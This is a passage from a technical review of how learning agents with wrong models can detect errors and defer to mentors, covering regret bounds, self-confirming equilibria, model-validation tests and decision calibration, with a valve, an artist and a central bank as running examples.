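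The agent may also be able to tell the worlds apart without risk. Suppose that at 45 degrees the liquid gives off a gas in the explosive world but not in the safe one, and that a detector would register the gas 30% of the time. If the agent has never used the detector, it can't tell from its log which world it is in, but in the explosive world ten readings would all miss the gas only 3% of the time. The worlds looked the same only because of what the agent had chosen to observe. If they differ only in what happens when the valve opens above 60 degrees, the agent has to risk an explosion to find out which one it is in.

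Outside information can also help distinguish the two worlds. A safety data sheet that gives 60 degrees as the limit is more probable in the explosive world, so once the agent has read it, its history no longer has the same probability in both worlds. The agent then depends on the sheet's reliability, because the same proof applies to two worlds that have identical sheets, one of which is wrong. People can investigate that reliability separately, for example by checking the manufacturer's sheets for other products. Deferring to a mentor helps for the same reason, but only if the mentor knows something that is not in the agent's log.

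### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that sees an input at each step and either acts or asks its mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The agent's score is the product of these probabilities, and its regret is how far this score falls below the mentor's.

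Their first, negative result is that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case regret approaches 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent knows all the inputs in advance. The proof divides the inputs into many narrow sections. In each section one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one. With a million steps, 1,000 questions, 30,000 sections and a risk that changes by at most 1 over the whole range of inputs, the agent has to guess in at least 29,000 sections, and a wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 120,000. After about 480,000 wrong guesses, its chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 2%.

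They then add two assumptions. The first, local generalisation, limits how much worse the mentor's action for one input can be when the agent uses it for another:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here μ(x, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe with action a on input x, π is the mentor's policy, and L is a constant. The other assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a class the agent knows and can learn. (For some classes, the inputs must also not be too concentrated.) At each step the agent then does the following:

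1. It picks a policy from the class, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor's past answers, and notes the action this policy proposes.
2. It finds the nearest earlier input for which the mentor, when asked because an input was unfamiliar, chose that same action.
3. If this input is farther away than a set threshold, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

If the mentor had approved openings only up to 49 degrees, a proposal to open at 65 would be 16 degrees from the nearest approved case, so the agent would ask the mentor. The agent also asks at random now and then, to keep learning which policies are good. Both its total regret and the share of steps on which it asks go to zero as T grows.

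The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn reward in an environment where some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets it. Regret is measured against a mentor who started from the same state and made all the decisions, so it keeps growing after the agent falls into a trap. Regret and the number of questions the agent asks both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions of the input. Ignoring constants, over a million steps the agent would ask about 32,000 questions in one dimension and about 530,000 in ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this growth is barely slower than T when n is large, and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

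These results still assume realizability, but the agent's class now has to contain only the mentor's policy, not the whole environment. This is a weaker assumption, because a policy that avoids disaster can be much simpler than the world it operates in. The assumption of local generalisation is harder to accept. Plaut and colleagues consider tumours on X-rays, where a spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption could fail for a representation that recorded only size. The valve has this kind of jump. Opening it at 59.9 degrees is safe and opening it at 60.1 is fatal, so an approval at the lower temperature could lead the agent to open it at the higher one.

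Plaut and colleagues answer that the two temperatures would not be close together in a better representation. The agent needs to know only how far each new input is from the old ones in that representation, not the representation itself. But a distance measure that separated 59.9 from 60.1 would already contain the missing fact about the valve. They say their algorithm in effect requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.

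### Abstaining when there is no mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing, which always earns zero. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for acting is positive at one familiar input and changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

One of their proofs adds payoffs to the indistinguishability argument. Suppose there are T rounds and every input lies at distance T from the familiar one. In one world acting always earns 1, and in the other it always loses LT − 1. Abstaining reveals nothing, so the agent's record is the same in both worlds until it first acts. If the worlds are equally likely, expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2 for an agent that acts even once and T/2 for one that never acts. Either way, regret grows in proportion to T, and the agent cannot prevent this by learning.

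If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm does better. It always abstains outside a region of radius ln T around the familiar input, where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, the radius is about 14 units. The algorithm divides the region into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that acting there loses. Its average regret per round goes to zero, although slowly if the inputs have many dimensions or are often far from the familiar input.

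This agent learns only from limited harm, since no loss inside the region can be much more than L times the radius. The method would suit a valve that leaked slightly at 61 degrees and badly at 80, but not one that exploded at 60. It also works only if doing nothing is safe, which would not be true of a pressure-relief valve, and if the designer knows L in advance.

### Guarantees for partly specified worlds

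Some researchers use hypotheses that describe the environment only partially. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a car. Physics limits where the car can be a moment from now but does not determine what the driver will do, so a hypothesis can list the possible outcomes without giving them probabilities. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develop a similar idea for agents that choose actions. Each hypothesis gives every action a set of probability distributions, and nature may pick a different one from the set each time, even in response to what the agent has done. The agent judges an action by its lowest expected reward over the set.

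For the valve, the hypothesis "no explosions below 50 degrees, and anything above that" is true in both worlds. An agent that held only this hypothesis would leave the valve shut at 65 degrees. Appel and Kosoy replace realizability with the requirement that the environment stay within what at least one hypothesis in the class allows. They contrast this with bounds that allow a small error but usually require the model to be nearly right everywhere, whereas real approximations tend to break down outside particular regions. Their condition is much easier to meet, but the agent still cannot confirm it from its own record, because "no explosions below 70 degrees" fits the valve's log just as well and is false in the explosive world.

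Infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory that Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, combines such sets with ordinary probabilities. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version and tested it on a choice between two slot machines. One pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the better machine sometimes loses the agent 1,000 units. The Bayesian agents start with a fixed probability that the world is risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent does not assign one and plans for the worse case.

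| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Worst-case planning protected the agent from a bad prior but made it give up most of the reward when nearly all the worlds were safe. The experiment does not test a missing hypothesis, because even the Bayesian agent that did badly gave risky worlds a probability of 1%. If the infra-Bayesian agent's set had contained no risky worlds, its worst case would have been a safe world, and it would have had no reason to avoid the trap.

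Theoretical work in this area measures regret against the best worst-case reward that any true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose the class also contains "the valve never explodes", which is true in the safe world and guarantees more reward than the vaguer hypothesis. To have low regret in that world, the agent must learn that the valve is safe, which it can do only by opening it at high temperatures. The introductory algorithm in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) does this kind of exploration explicitly. It first tries actions whose possible results it cannot yet describe. When there are none, it picks the action whose worst case looks best under optimistic guesses. A refined version runs in polynomial time and has regret of about √T when the rewards and constraints are linear, but slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so they probably have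 no efficient algorithm.

This kind of exploration is acceptable when a bad result affects only one round. Appel and Kosoy assume a known reward between 0 and 1 in each round, so an explosion that the plant could repair overnight would reduce the agent's total reward by at most one. If the explosion destroyed the plant, every action afterwards would earn nothing. A true hypothesis would then have to allow zero reward for every action, because the sets in this framework do not depend on past events. The hypothesis's worst-case value would be zero, so the agent would meet the guarantee even if it had blown up the plant on the first day.

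## How an agent's own actions hide or expose its errors

The valve agent's log was consistent with two different worlds only because the agent had never opened the valve above 50 degrees. Supporters of self-testing assume that a wrong model will eventually predict badly. Sceptics reply that an agent with a wrong model uses it to choose actions, and those actions may never produce the data that would refute it. Economists have studied this problem in detail because firms, workers and central banks also learn from data that their own decisions create.

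### Wrong models that predict correctly

Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, gives the example of an artist who repeatedly chooses an effort a of 0, 1 or 2. Effort costs a(a + 0.5), and average sales are

(a + talent) × demand

The artist's talent is 1 and demand is 2, so an effort of 1 is best. It earns 2.5 on average, compared with 2 for no effort and 1 for an effort of 2. But the artist is certain that her talent is 2 and uses her sales only to estimate demand. When sales disappoint her, she blames demand and works less. At zero effort her sales average 2, which she explains by a demand of 1, since (0 + 2) × 1 = 2. She thinks an effort of 1 would bring in 3 and cost 1.5, leaving less than the 2 she earns with no effort, so she stays at zero.

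Her forecasts are now exactly right, so no predictive check, calibration test or e-process applied to her sales will ever find a real fault in those forecasts. An effort of 1 would bring in 4 on average instead of the 3 she expects, but she never makes that effort because her model implies it would lose money.

In a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine developed in the 1990s, an agent's actions are the best ones according to its beliefs, and its beliefs correctly predict the results of those actions. The beliefs may still be wrong about every action the agent does not take.

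Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016, does not require the forecasts to be right. It applies Berk's theorem to an agent that influences its own data. Let σ(a) be the share of the time that the agent takes action a, q*(·|a) the true distribution of results, and q_θ(·|a) the distribution under hypothesis θ. The best-fitting hypotheses are those that minimise

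Σ σ(a) × D(q*(·|a) ‖ q_θ(·|a))

where the sum is over actions and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent believes only best-fitting hypotheses, and every action it takes is optimal under such a belief. If a believed hypothesis also has a divergence of zero for every action taken, the equilibrium is self-confirming. Esponda and Pouzo review the theory in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026).

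An example in *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) shows how the two concepts differ. A seller can charge 2 or 10. Demand is 42 minus 4 times the price, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so on average the seller sells 34 units at the low price, earning 68, and 2 units at the high price, earning 20. But the seller assumes that the slope is between 1.5 and 2.5 and the intercept between 28 and 32.

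In the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, the seller charges the low price a quarter of the time. The best-fitting hypothesis is then a slope of 2.5 and an intercept of 30, under which both prices earn 50, so the seller has no reason to prefer either. But the seller forecasts sales of 25 units at the low price and 5 at the high price, when actual sales are 34 and 2. These errors are nine and three standard deviations, so a predictive check would find them within a few sales. Unlike the artist, the seller could therefore discover the misspecification by testing.

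### A central bank that tests its model

Cho and Kasa (2015), in *Learning and Model Validation*, studied a decision-maker that suspects all its models are wrong, tests the current one in every period and replaces it when it fails. They used a model that the economist Thomas Sargent published in 1999 to explain the rise and fall of American inflation. A central bank chooses a target x for inflation and wants to keep both unemployment u and inflation π low, so it minimises the average of u² + π². The true equations are

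u = u* − θ(π − x) + v₁  and  π = x + v₂

where u* is the natural rate of unemployment and v₁ and v₂ are random shocks. The public expects inflation to equal the target, so only surprise inflation, π − x, reduces unemployment. The bank instead assumes a fixed trade-off, known as a Phillips curve:

u = γ₀ + γ₁π

It estimates γ₀ and γ₁ from the data, giving recent data more weight, and sets the target that would be best if its estimates were right.

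With Sargent's values, the natural rate is 5% and θ is 1. If the bank keeps its target at 5%, all variation in inflation is a surprise, and each point of surprise inflation reduces unemployment by one point. The bank therefore estimates that u = 10 − π and concludes that zero inflation would mean 10% unemployment and a loss of 100, compared with a loss of 50 at its present target. In fact, unemployment would still be 5% at zero inflation, and the loss would be 25. The 5% target is a self-confirming equilibrium, and the bank stays there because its model overestimates the loss at zero inflation.

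Cho and Kasa simulated four strategies with the same random shocks:

| Strategy | What the bank does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sargent's original learning | Keeps re-estimating the Phillips curve | Inflation climbs to 5%, occasionally collapses to zero, then climbs again |
| Recursive t-test | Also tests whether γ₁ is zero, and targets zero inflation unless the data reject this | Almost the same, with a slightly slower return to 5% |
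| Bayesian averaging | Averages the targets of two models, weighted by their probabilities | Settles on the Phillips curve |
| Model validation | Uses one model at a time and replaces it when it fails a test | Inflation falls to zero and stays there |

The occasional collapses in the original version begin by chance, when a run of shocks makes the trade-off look weaker and the bank lowers its target. Inflation falls without any rise in unemployment, which makes the trade-off look weaker still, so the bank keeps lowering its target until it reaches zero. Surprises then reveal the old correlation again, and the bank gradually returns to 5%. The t-test fails because it only checks for a correlation between inflation and unemployment, which exists but which the bank cannot exploit.

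The other two strategies add a second model, u = γ₀ + ε, in which inflation has no effect on unemployment and the best target is zero. That target is correct, but this vertical Phillips curve is also misspecified, because it treats the effect of surprise inflation as noise. The averaging bank began with equal probabilities for the two models. It favoured the vertical curve for a while, then became convinced of the original Phillips curve and remained so.

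Bayes' rule favoured the model that better predicted unemployment from one period to the next. If the two shocks have equal variance and the target is steady, the vertical curve leaves twice as much variance unexplained, which is about half a bit of evidence against it per period. After 20 periods, the odds would have shifted by a factor of about 1,000 towards the model whose advice was worse.

The validating bank uses a Lagrange multiplier test, which needs no rival model. Each period, it measures how strongly the newest data push the estimates away from their current values, and it averages these pushes over time. The bank tolerates gradual drift but rejects its model if the push is large and sustained. It then picks a model at random, favoring those that have forecast well.

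In the simulation, the bank started at the 5% equilibrium with the original Phillips curve. When a collapse in inflation began, the estimates moved too fast, the test rejected the curve and the bank switched to the vertical one. In a separate run of Sargent's model, the test statistic reached about 16 during collapses, against a conventional threshold of about 6. The bank kept testing the vertical curve, but Cho and Kasa estimate that this curve would fail the test only about once in 300,000 periods. Their formula predicts a collapse under the original curve about every 105 periods, although collapses were rarer in the simulations.

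This is good evidence that testing can succeed where averaging fails, but the test did not detect the error while the bank was in the trap. At 5% inflation the model fits the data its own policy generates, so it passes the test. Cho and Kasa describe the rejections as false alarms in a sense, because they occur when chance moves a model away from an equilibrium in which it predicts correctly. The bank escaped because accidental changes in its policy produced unusual data and its list included a model with the right policy.

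### When testing selects the worse model

In Cho and Kasa's other example, the bank has two ways to estimate the trade-off. The "Classical" fit explains unemployment by inflation, as before. The "Keynesian" fit explains inflation by unemployment:

π = β₀ + β₁u

Both fits leave out expectations, but the Keynesian fit also makes inflation look less responsive to unemployment than it is, because unemployment moves partly for reasons unrelated to inflation. With θ at 1 and shocks of equal variance, the estimated β₁ is −0.5. The bank then believes that cutting inflation by one point raises unemployment by two points, twice the Classical estimate. Its self-confirming inflation target is 10% instead of 5%, although average unemployment is 5% in both cases.

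The validating bank nonetheless ends up using the Keynesian fit almost all the time. Unemployment varies more than inflation, so the bank estimates the Keynesian slope more precisely, and its estimates rarely drift far enough to fail the test. The Classical fit fails more often, and its failures would even be useful, because inflation falls towards zero during them.

Cho and Kasa prove that, as the bank gives each new observation less weight, it almost always uses the model that is hardest to dislodge from its own equilibrium. How the bank chooses a replacement does not affect which model this is, as long as every model keeps some chance of selection. It need not be the true model or the one with the best results. They note that a test based on outcomes would favour the Classical fit, and conjecture that adding the vertical curve to the list would again lead the bank to zero inflation.

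The example shows that an agent's long record of passed tests may reflect how firmly its model is fixed in its equilibrium. If each bank deferred when its model failed, the Keynesian bank would call its mentor less often than the Classical bank, although it needs help more.

### Rivals that cannot win

Cho and Kasa's bank tests its model against the data alone. Ba studies an agent that compares its model with a rival and switches only if the rival explains the data much better. The agent computes the Bayes factor

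λ = P(data | rival) ÷ P(data | current model)

and switches when λ exceeds a threshold α, which is greater than 1. It switches back if λ later falls below 1/α. Meanwhile it always acts on the model it currently holds. Ba asks which wrong models can persist, meaning that there is a positive probability that the agent eventually settles on them forever.

A wrong model can persist against every rival, including the truth, if it meets two conditions:

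- **It has a suitable self-confirming equilibrium.** An agent that used only this model must have a positive probability of eventually taking only the actions in that equilibrium.
- **Its prior is concentrated enough.** The prior probability of the parameter values that support such equilibria must exceed 1/α.

The second condition follows from how the Bayes factor works. Suppose the artist's prior gives probability w to a demand of 1, which predicts her sales perfectly at zero effort. As long as she makes no effort, her model gives the data at least w times the probability that the truth gives them, so the Bayes factor in favour of the truth can never exceed 1/w. If w is 10%, the factor is at most 10 and cannot reach an α of 20, however many years of sales she records. Any advantage the true model has comes from data recorded before she settled on her belief, and it stops growing once the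 two models make the same predictions about everything she does. A rival that is also wrong could overtake her model only by luck, and by Ville's inequality the probability of that is below one.

Raising the threshold for switching models does not make an agent keep a model with no self-confirming equilibrium forever. Suppose the artist underestimates her talent and believes it is 0. At an effort of 1 her sales average 4, so she infers a demand of 4 and raises her effort to 2. Sales then average 6, which implies a demand of 3, so she returns to an effort of 1. She alternates between these efforts for as long as she keeps the model, because no single level of demand explains both results. Evidence for the true model keeps accumulating until it passes whatever threshold she has set, and she switches.

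In an earlier version of the paper, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), Ba finds a similar asymmetry among investors. Extreme pessimists stay out of the stock market and learn nothing, while extreme optimists trade and gradually discover their mistake. More generally, an agent keeps an error that makes it avoid an action, but discovers one that leads it to try the action. The valve agent wrongly expects its action to go well, so it would discover its error on the next warm day, but the plant would be lost.

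The switching rule can also replace a correct model with a wrong one. If a correct model has many possible parameter values, its prior may be spread so thinly that early noise favours a simpler rival. The agent may then settle into that rival's self-confirming equilibrium. Lowering the threshold makes it easier for the agent to abandon both wrong and correct models.

### Errors that survive in a population

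Fudenberg and Lanzani consider a large population instead of one agent. Each generation learns from the actions and results of the one before, and models that lead to better results spread. A few people then expand their hypothesis class, and the question is whether the population returns to its old behaviour.

If the old behaviour was a self-confirming equilibrium, it persists however the hypothesis class is enlarged. The existing hypothesis already fits the data perfectly, so no larger class can explain the data better, and agents who use one have no reason to act differently.

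Other equilibria can also survive because the newcomers draw the wrong conclusion from their better model. Suppose the seller assumes instead that the slope is between 3 and 3⅓ and the intercept between 33 and 40. The seller's belief settles at a slope of 3⅓ and an intercept of 40, which predicts sales of 33.3 units at the low price and 6.7 at the high one. There is a range of equilibria, which differ in how often sellers charge the low price. In one, they charge it 35 times out of 36, so almost all the data come from the low price, where they sell 34 units, slightly more than expected. A seller with slightly wider limits explains the extra sales by raising the intercept, concludes that the high price is better, and earns 20 instead of 68. When sellers charge the low price less than about 97% of the time, the same widening raises the slope and leads to the right price.

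A mentor who responds to a failed check by slightly enlarging the agent's hypothesis class could cause the same overreaction. The existing data came from actions chosen using the old model, so they may contain little information about the part of the model that matters most.

### Doubt that grows with misfit

The agent in Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, does not switch models. It becomes more cautious as its models fit worse. It judges each action by the average, over the hypotheses q it believes in, of

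min over p of { expected payoff under p + D(p‖q) ÷ λ }

Here p is any distribution of results, including ones outside the agent's class. The agent imagines an opponent who replaces q with a worse p but is penalized for moving far from q. When λ is near zero, the penalty is so large that the agent trusts its hypotheses. When λ is very high, the agent plans for the worst result those hypotheses allow.

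Lanzani lets λ depend on the agent's record after t observations:

λ = [log-likelihood of the best unrestricted model − log-likelihood of the agent's best model] ÷ (c × t)

The unrestricted models come from a much broader set than the agent's hypothesis class, and the constant c determines how much misfit the agent tolerates.

This rule would help Fudenberg and Lanzani's original seller. Suppose the seller always charges 2. The best hypothesis, with a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of 32, predicts 29 sales instead of the actual 34. With noise of variance 1, this is a misfit of 5² ÷ 2 = 12.5 per observation, so λ is 12.5 if c is 1. For normally distributed results, the formula reduces to the expected payoff minus a penalty of λ/2 times the payoff's variance. Under the same hypothesis, the high price has an expected payoff of 170 and a penalty of 50λ, or 625, while the low price has an expected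 payoff of 58 and a penalty of 25. The seller therefore keeps charging the low price, which is the right one, even though it never finds the right model.

Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, this agent has two properties. Its long-run average payoff is at least close to what it could guarantee whatever the results. If its models are nearly right, it also does almost as well as the worst self-confirming equilibrium that an agent with a correct model could get stuck in. Rules that always react much more strongly or much more weakly to misfit lack one of these properties in some problems. A very lenient agent that settles on an action ends up in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, while a very demanding agent ends up planning for the worst case.

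Neither property protects the artist. Her misfit at zero effort is zero, so her λ approaches zero and she trusts her model completely. Doubt based on observed misfit helps against errors in an agent's predictions about the actions it takes, but not about the actions it avoids.

An agent's doubt about its model can also rise and fall repeatedly. In Lanzani's version of the central bank, the bank chooses between a conservative and an aggressive policy, and its model omits the fact that the aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. Under the conservative policy, its forecasts are accurate and its doubt fades, so it switches to the aggressive policy. The results then no longer fit its model, so its doubt grows and it returns to the conservative policy. For small enough values of c, the bank never settles on either policy.

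An agent that defers when misfit is high could follow the same cycle. If its mentor chooses only actions that the agent's model predicts well, the measured misfit will fall while the mentor is in control, and the agent will take over again with the same wrong model.

### Trying an action to test the model

An agent can avoid such traps by occasionally taking an action that is suboptimal under its model. Suppose the artist's sales have noise with a standard deviation of 1, and she probes with an effort of 1 in 5% of periods. No single level of demand then fits both the periods with effort and those without. Her best estimate of demand rises to about 1.04, so she still chooses zero effort in the other periods, but evidence for the true model over hers accumulates at an average of about 0.022 natural-log units per period. By the formula for the delay of an e-process, a bettor who knew the truth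 would reach a threshold of 20 after about 134 periods, which would include about seven probes. Without probes, the expected delay is infinite.

The most useful probes are those where the agent's model and a plausible rival make very different predictions. At zero inflation, the central bank's model predicts 10% unemployment and the vertical curve predicts 5%, so a short period with a target of zero would be far more informative than years of small surprises around 5%. Choosing probes this way does not invalidate an e-process.

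The agent's own calculations give it little reason to probe. The artist expects to lose 0.5 on each probe, although she would gain 0.5. She is certain of her talent, so she sees no value in testing it. The bank expects probing to double its loss. A Bayesian agent values information only if it helps the agent choose among the hypotheses it already has. Ba's agent, for example, may experiment to learn the parameters of its current model but never to find out whether another model is better. An agent will probe to test its whole model class only if the designer adds a rule for doing so or the agent puts some prior probability on a model outside the class.

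Cho and Kasa interpret their bank's random choice after a rejection as experimentation, but the bank experiments only after a test has failed. Fudenberg and Lanzani note that forced experiments would move even agents with correct models away from bad self-confirming equilibria. They leave such experiments out of their main definition because they expect them to be rare.

Probing is reasonable for the artist because a bad period does her little harm and the next one starts afresh. For the valve agent, a probe above 60 degrees could destroy the plant, even if it probes rarely. If the agent opened the valve on 1% of warm days, the chance that it had done so at least once would be 63% after 100 warm days and over 99.9% after 1,000. Probing less often reduces the average harm when each probe does limited damage, but it only delays a probe that destroys the plant.

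An agent that probes therefore needs to know in advance which mistakes it can undo, and its model may be wrong about that too. The limits on its probing must come from another source, such as a designer's list of permitted experiments or an assumption that harm grows gradually, as in Liaw and Plaut's work on abstaining. Within those limits, the agent can look for a safer sign of the same error, like the gas the valve agent could detect at 45 degrees.

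### Data from a mentor's actions

Deference can also supply observations that the agent would never have produced itself. If the central bank gave up control for one period to a mentor who set a target of zero, it would see 5% unemployment where its model predicted 10%. The mentor would not have to explain anything, and the bank would only have to record its forecast and the result.

Fudenberg and Lanzani describe a similar effect in their population. People with a new model may earn no more than the rest, but their actions can produce data that lead others to change their behaviour while keeping the old model. They also suggest that a closed group whose members have the same preferences is more likely to keep a wrong belief, because everyone takes the same actions. By the same reasoning, a mentor that shares the agent's model and goals, such as another copy of the agent, would add little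 new data. A mentor that acts differently can provide useful data even if its judgement is no better than the agent's.

However, a trigger that depends on failed tests would never produce these data in a self-confirming equilibrium, because the agent would pass every test and never hand over control. Some hand-overs would have to happen regardless of test results. Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent does this with random trial runs, although these runs are meant to teach the agent what its mentors know. If the artist gave a mentor control in 5% of periods and the mentor always made an effort of 1, the expected delay would be 134 periods, the same as with her own probes.

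Mentors with outside knowledge can also choose safer experiments than the agent could, though these may not expose its error. A mentor who knows that the valve explodes above 60 degrees will never open it at 65, so the agent's record still contains no explosion and its model still passes its checks. The agent does see the mentor leave the valve shut, but it can't learn from this if it models only the valve. It also needs hypotheses that explain the mentor's choices, for example that mentors tend to avoid dangerous actions.

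After the mentor returns control, the agent's tests may also need adjusting. Cho and Kasa continually re-estimate every model in their bank, including those not in use, so a model brought back into use has adapted to data from another model's policy and may fit badly at first. They therefore start each test with a high threshold and lower it as the model settles. An agent that did this after every hand-over would avoid some false alarms, but would be least likely to notice a real error just when the mentor's actions had produced the most revealing data.

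## Which model failures should trigger deference

The artist's model passed every test although its error cost her money. A model can also fail a test because of a harmless error. An agent that calls its mentor after every failed test then wastes the mentor's time, and with enough data it will do so whatever model it uses.

### Why enough data rejects every model

*Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (Lindsay and Liu, 2009) quotes the statistician Joseph Berkson, who claimed in 1938 that a chi-square test would reject a normal curve fitted to about 200,000 real measurements of any physical quantity. He added that if one knows in advance how the test will turn out on a large sample, there is no use in running it on a smaller one. Box put the general point in 1976 as "All models are wrong, but some are useful."

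Very small departures from a model can be enough to make a test reject it. Lindsay and Liu tested whether the heights of 2,603 women followed a normal curve, and the test did not reject the normal curve (p > 0.10). When they rounded the same heights to whole centimetres, the p-value fell to 0.000.

Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time and an agent models it as fair. Over 62,500 tosses, the model predicts 31,250 heads with a standard deviation of 125. The coin produces 31,875 on average, five standard deviations above the prediction, so nearly any test will reject the model. But suppose the agent's only decision is whether to pay 0.55 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next toss is heads. The ticket is worth buying only if the probability of heads is above 0.55, so the agent declines it, as it would if it knew the true bias.

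Correcting the model only delays the next alarm. If a mentor changes the bias to 0.51 and the exact value is 0.5103, a test at the 5% level will reject the new model half the time after about 11 million tosses. An e-process has the same problem, because its limit on false alarms applies only when the model is exactly right. For example, a bettor who knew that the bias was 0.51 would reach a wealth of 20 against the fair-coin model after about 15,000 tosses, which is enough to reject that model at the 5% level.

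### Tolerating small errors

In 1954, the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed testing whether the truth lies within a distance c of a model, rather than whether the model is exactly true. Here c is the largest difference that has no practical importance.

Suppose the agent tolerates any bias from 0.45 to 0.55. After 62,500 tosses, a 5% test of the upper limit rejects the model only if the share of heads exceeds about 0.553. The expected share for the 0.51 coin is more than 20 standard deviations below that, and more tosses make a false alarm even less likely. A coin with a bias of 0.56 would almost always fail the test.

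Hodges and Lehmann did not explain in detail how to choose c. Lindsay and Liu, who find distances between distributions hard to interpret, propose a model credibility index, N*, the sample size at which a 5% test would reject the model half the time. For the fair-coin model, N* is about 9,600 tosses if the true probability of heads is 0.51 and about 380 if it is 0.55. Unlike a p-value, N* does not depend on how much data the agent has collected, so an agent could defer whenever N* fell below a fixed minimum.

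In one of their examples, a test firmly rejected a normal curve for the blood pressures of 1,239 women (p = 0.0016). N* was 315, and the test rejected the curve for only 13% of samples of 100. Estimating N* takes many more than N* observations, however. In a simulation where N* was 485, estimates of the rejection rate from 1,000 observations had a standard deviation of about 0.25 around the true value of 0.5. With 10,000 observations, the standard deviation was 0.07.

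A small distance between the model and the truth does not guarantee a small loss. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of fitting a normal curve to data from an exponential distribution. The fitted mean may be accurate while the probability of a particular interval is badly wrong. Similarly, if the coin ticket cost 0.505, buying it would be worth 0.005 per toss, and an agent that trusted the fair-coin model would forgo about 312 units over 62,500 tosses. The test that tolerates biases up to 0.55 would not detect this error.

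### Testing the loss

An agent can place the tolerance on its loss instead. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes such a measure, the payoff that a decision-maker loses by trusting miscalibrated forecasts. Let u(a, y) be the payoff of action a when the outcome is y, and let a_p be the action that looks best under forecast p. The loss is

[max over σ of E u(σ(p), y)] − E u(a_p, y)

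where σ is any rule that assigns an action to each forecast. Since the fair-coin model always forecasts 0.5, the only rules are to buy every ticket or none. The loss is zero when tickets cost 0.55 and 0.005 per toss when they cost 0.505. An agent that tolerated a loss of 0.001 per toss would almost never raise an alarm over the 0.55 ticket. With the 0.505 ticket, a 5% test would raise one nearly two-thirds of the time after 62,500 tosses. The agent must see the results of tosses it did not bet on, or it could not calculate what it had missed.

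The measure compares the agent only with others who have the same forecasts. A forecaster that gives every one of the thousand alternating bits a probability of exactly 0.5 has zero loss for every possible decision, although someone who noticed the pattern could win every bet. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) makes the same distinction with two very different calibrated forecasters, one of which gives the true probabilities.

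On the alternating stream, the coin agent that learns its bias as it goes gives a forecast for a 1 slightly below 0.5 only when the next bit is 1. Someone who bought the 0.55 ticket only when the forecast was below 0.5 would gain 0.45 every second toss, so the agent would lose about 0.225 per toss. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* treats this sensitivity to tiny differences between forecasts as a defect in a related measure, expected calibration error, and describes a smooth version that ignores them. The coin agent's error under the smooth version would be close to zero.

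### Calibration for the decisions at hand

A forecaster often does not know which decisions its users face. It could aim for full calibration, which covers the probabilities of all outcomes together, but the data needed to achieve this grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, require less. They choose a set of loss functions, and call a forecaster decision-calibrated for that set if

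E ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p)) = E ℓ(Y, δ(p))

for every loss function ℓ in the set and every decision rule δ that is optimal for some loss function in it. Ŷ is an outcome drawn from the forecast p, and Y is the real outcome. A user whose loss function is in the set then knows the average loss in advance, and cannot reduce it by adopting the rule of another user in the set.

If users choose among a limited number of actions, the data needed grow only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes. Zhao and colleagues adjusted neural networks' forecasts in this way, which improved decisions based on images of skin lesions and everyday objects.

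For an agent that considers only the 0.55 ticket, the fair-coin model is decision-calibrated, because the agent declines and its expected and actual gains are both zero. If a ticket that costs 0.45 is also available, the agent rightly buys it, expecting to gain 0.05 per toss, but gains 0.06 on average. The model is then no longer decision-calibrated, and after 62,500 tosses the gap is again five standard deviations. Decision calibration determines which errors count, but the agent still needs a tolerance for their size.

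### How close the best action is to changing

Watson and Holmes ask how much a model must change before a different action becomes best. They consider every distribution π within a Kullback-Leibler divergence C of the agent's current distribution π_I, and find the one that gives an action a the highest expected loss. It has the form

π(θ) ∝ π_I(θ) × exp[λ L_a(θ)]

where L_a(θ) is the loss of action a in state θ, and λ grows with C. This shifts probability towards the states in which the action does badly. To compare two actions, one uses the difference between their losses.

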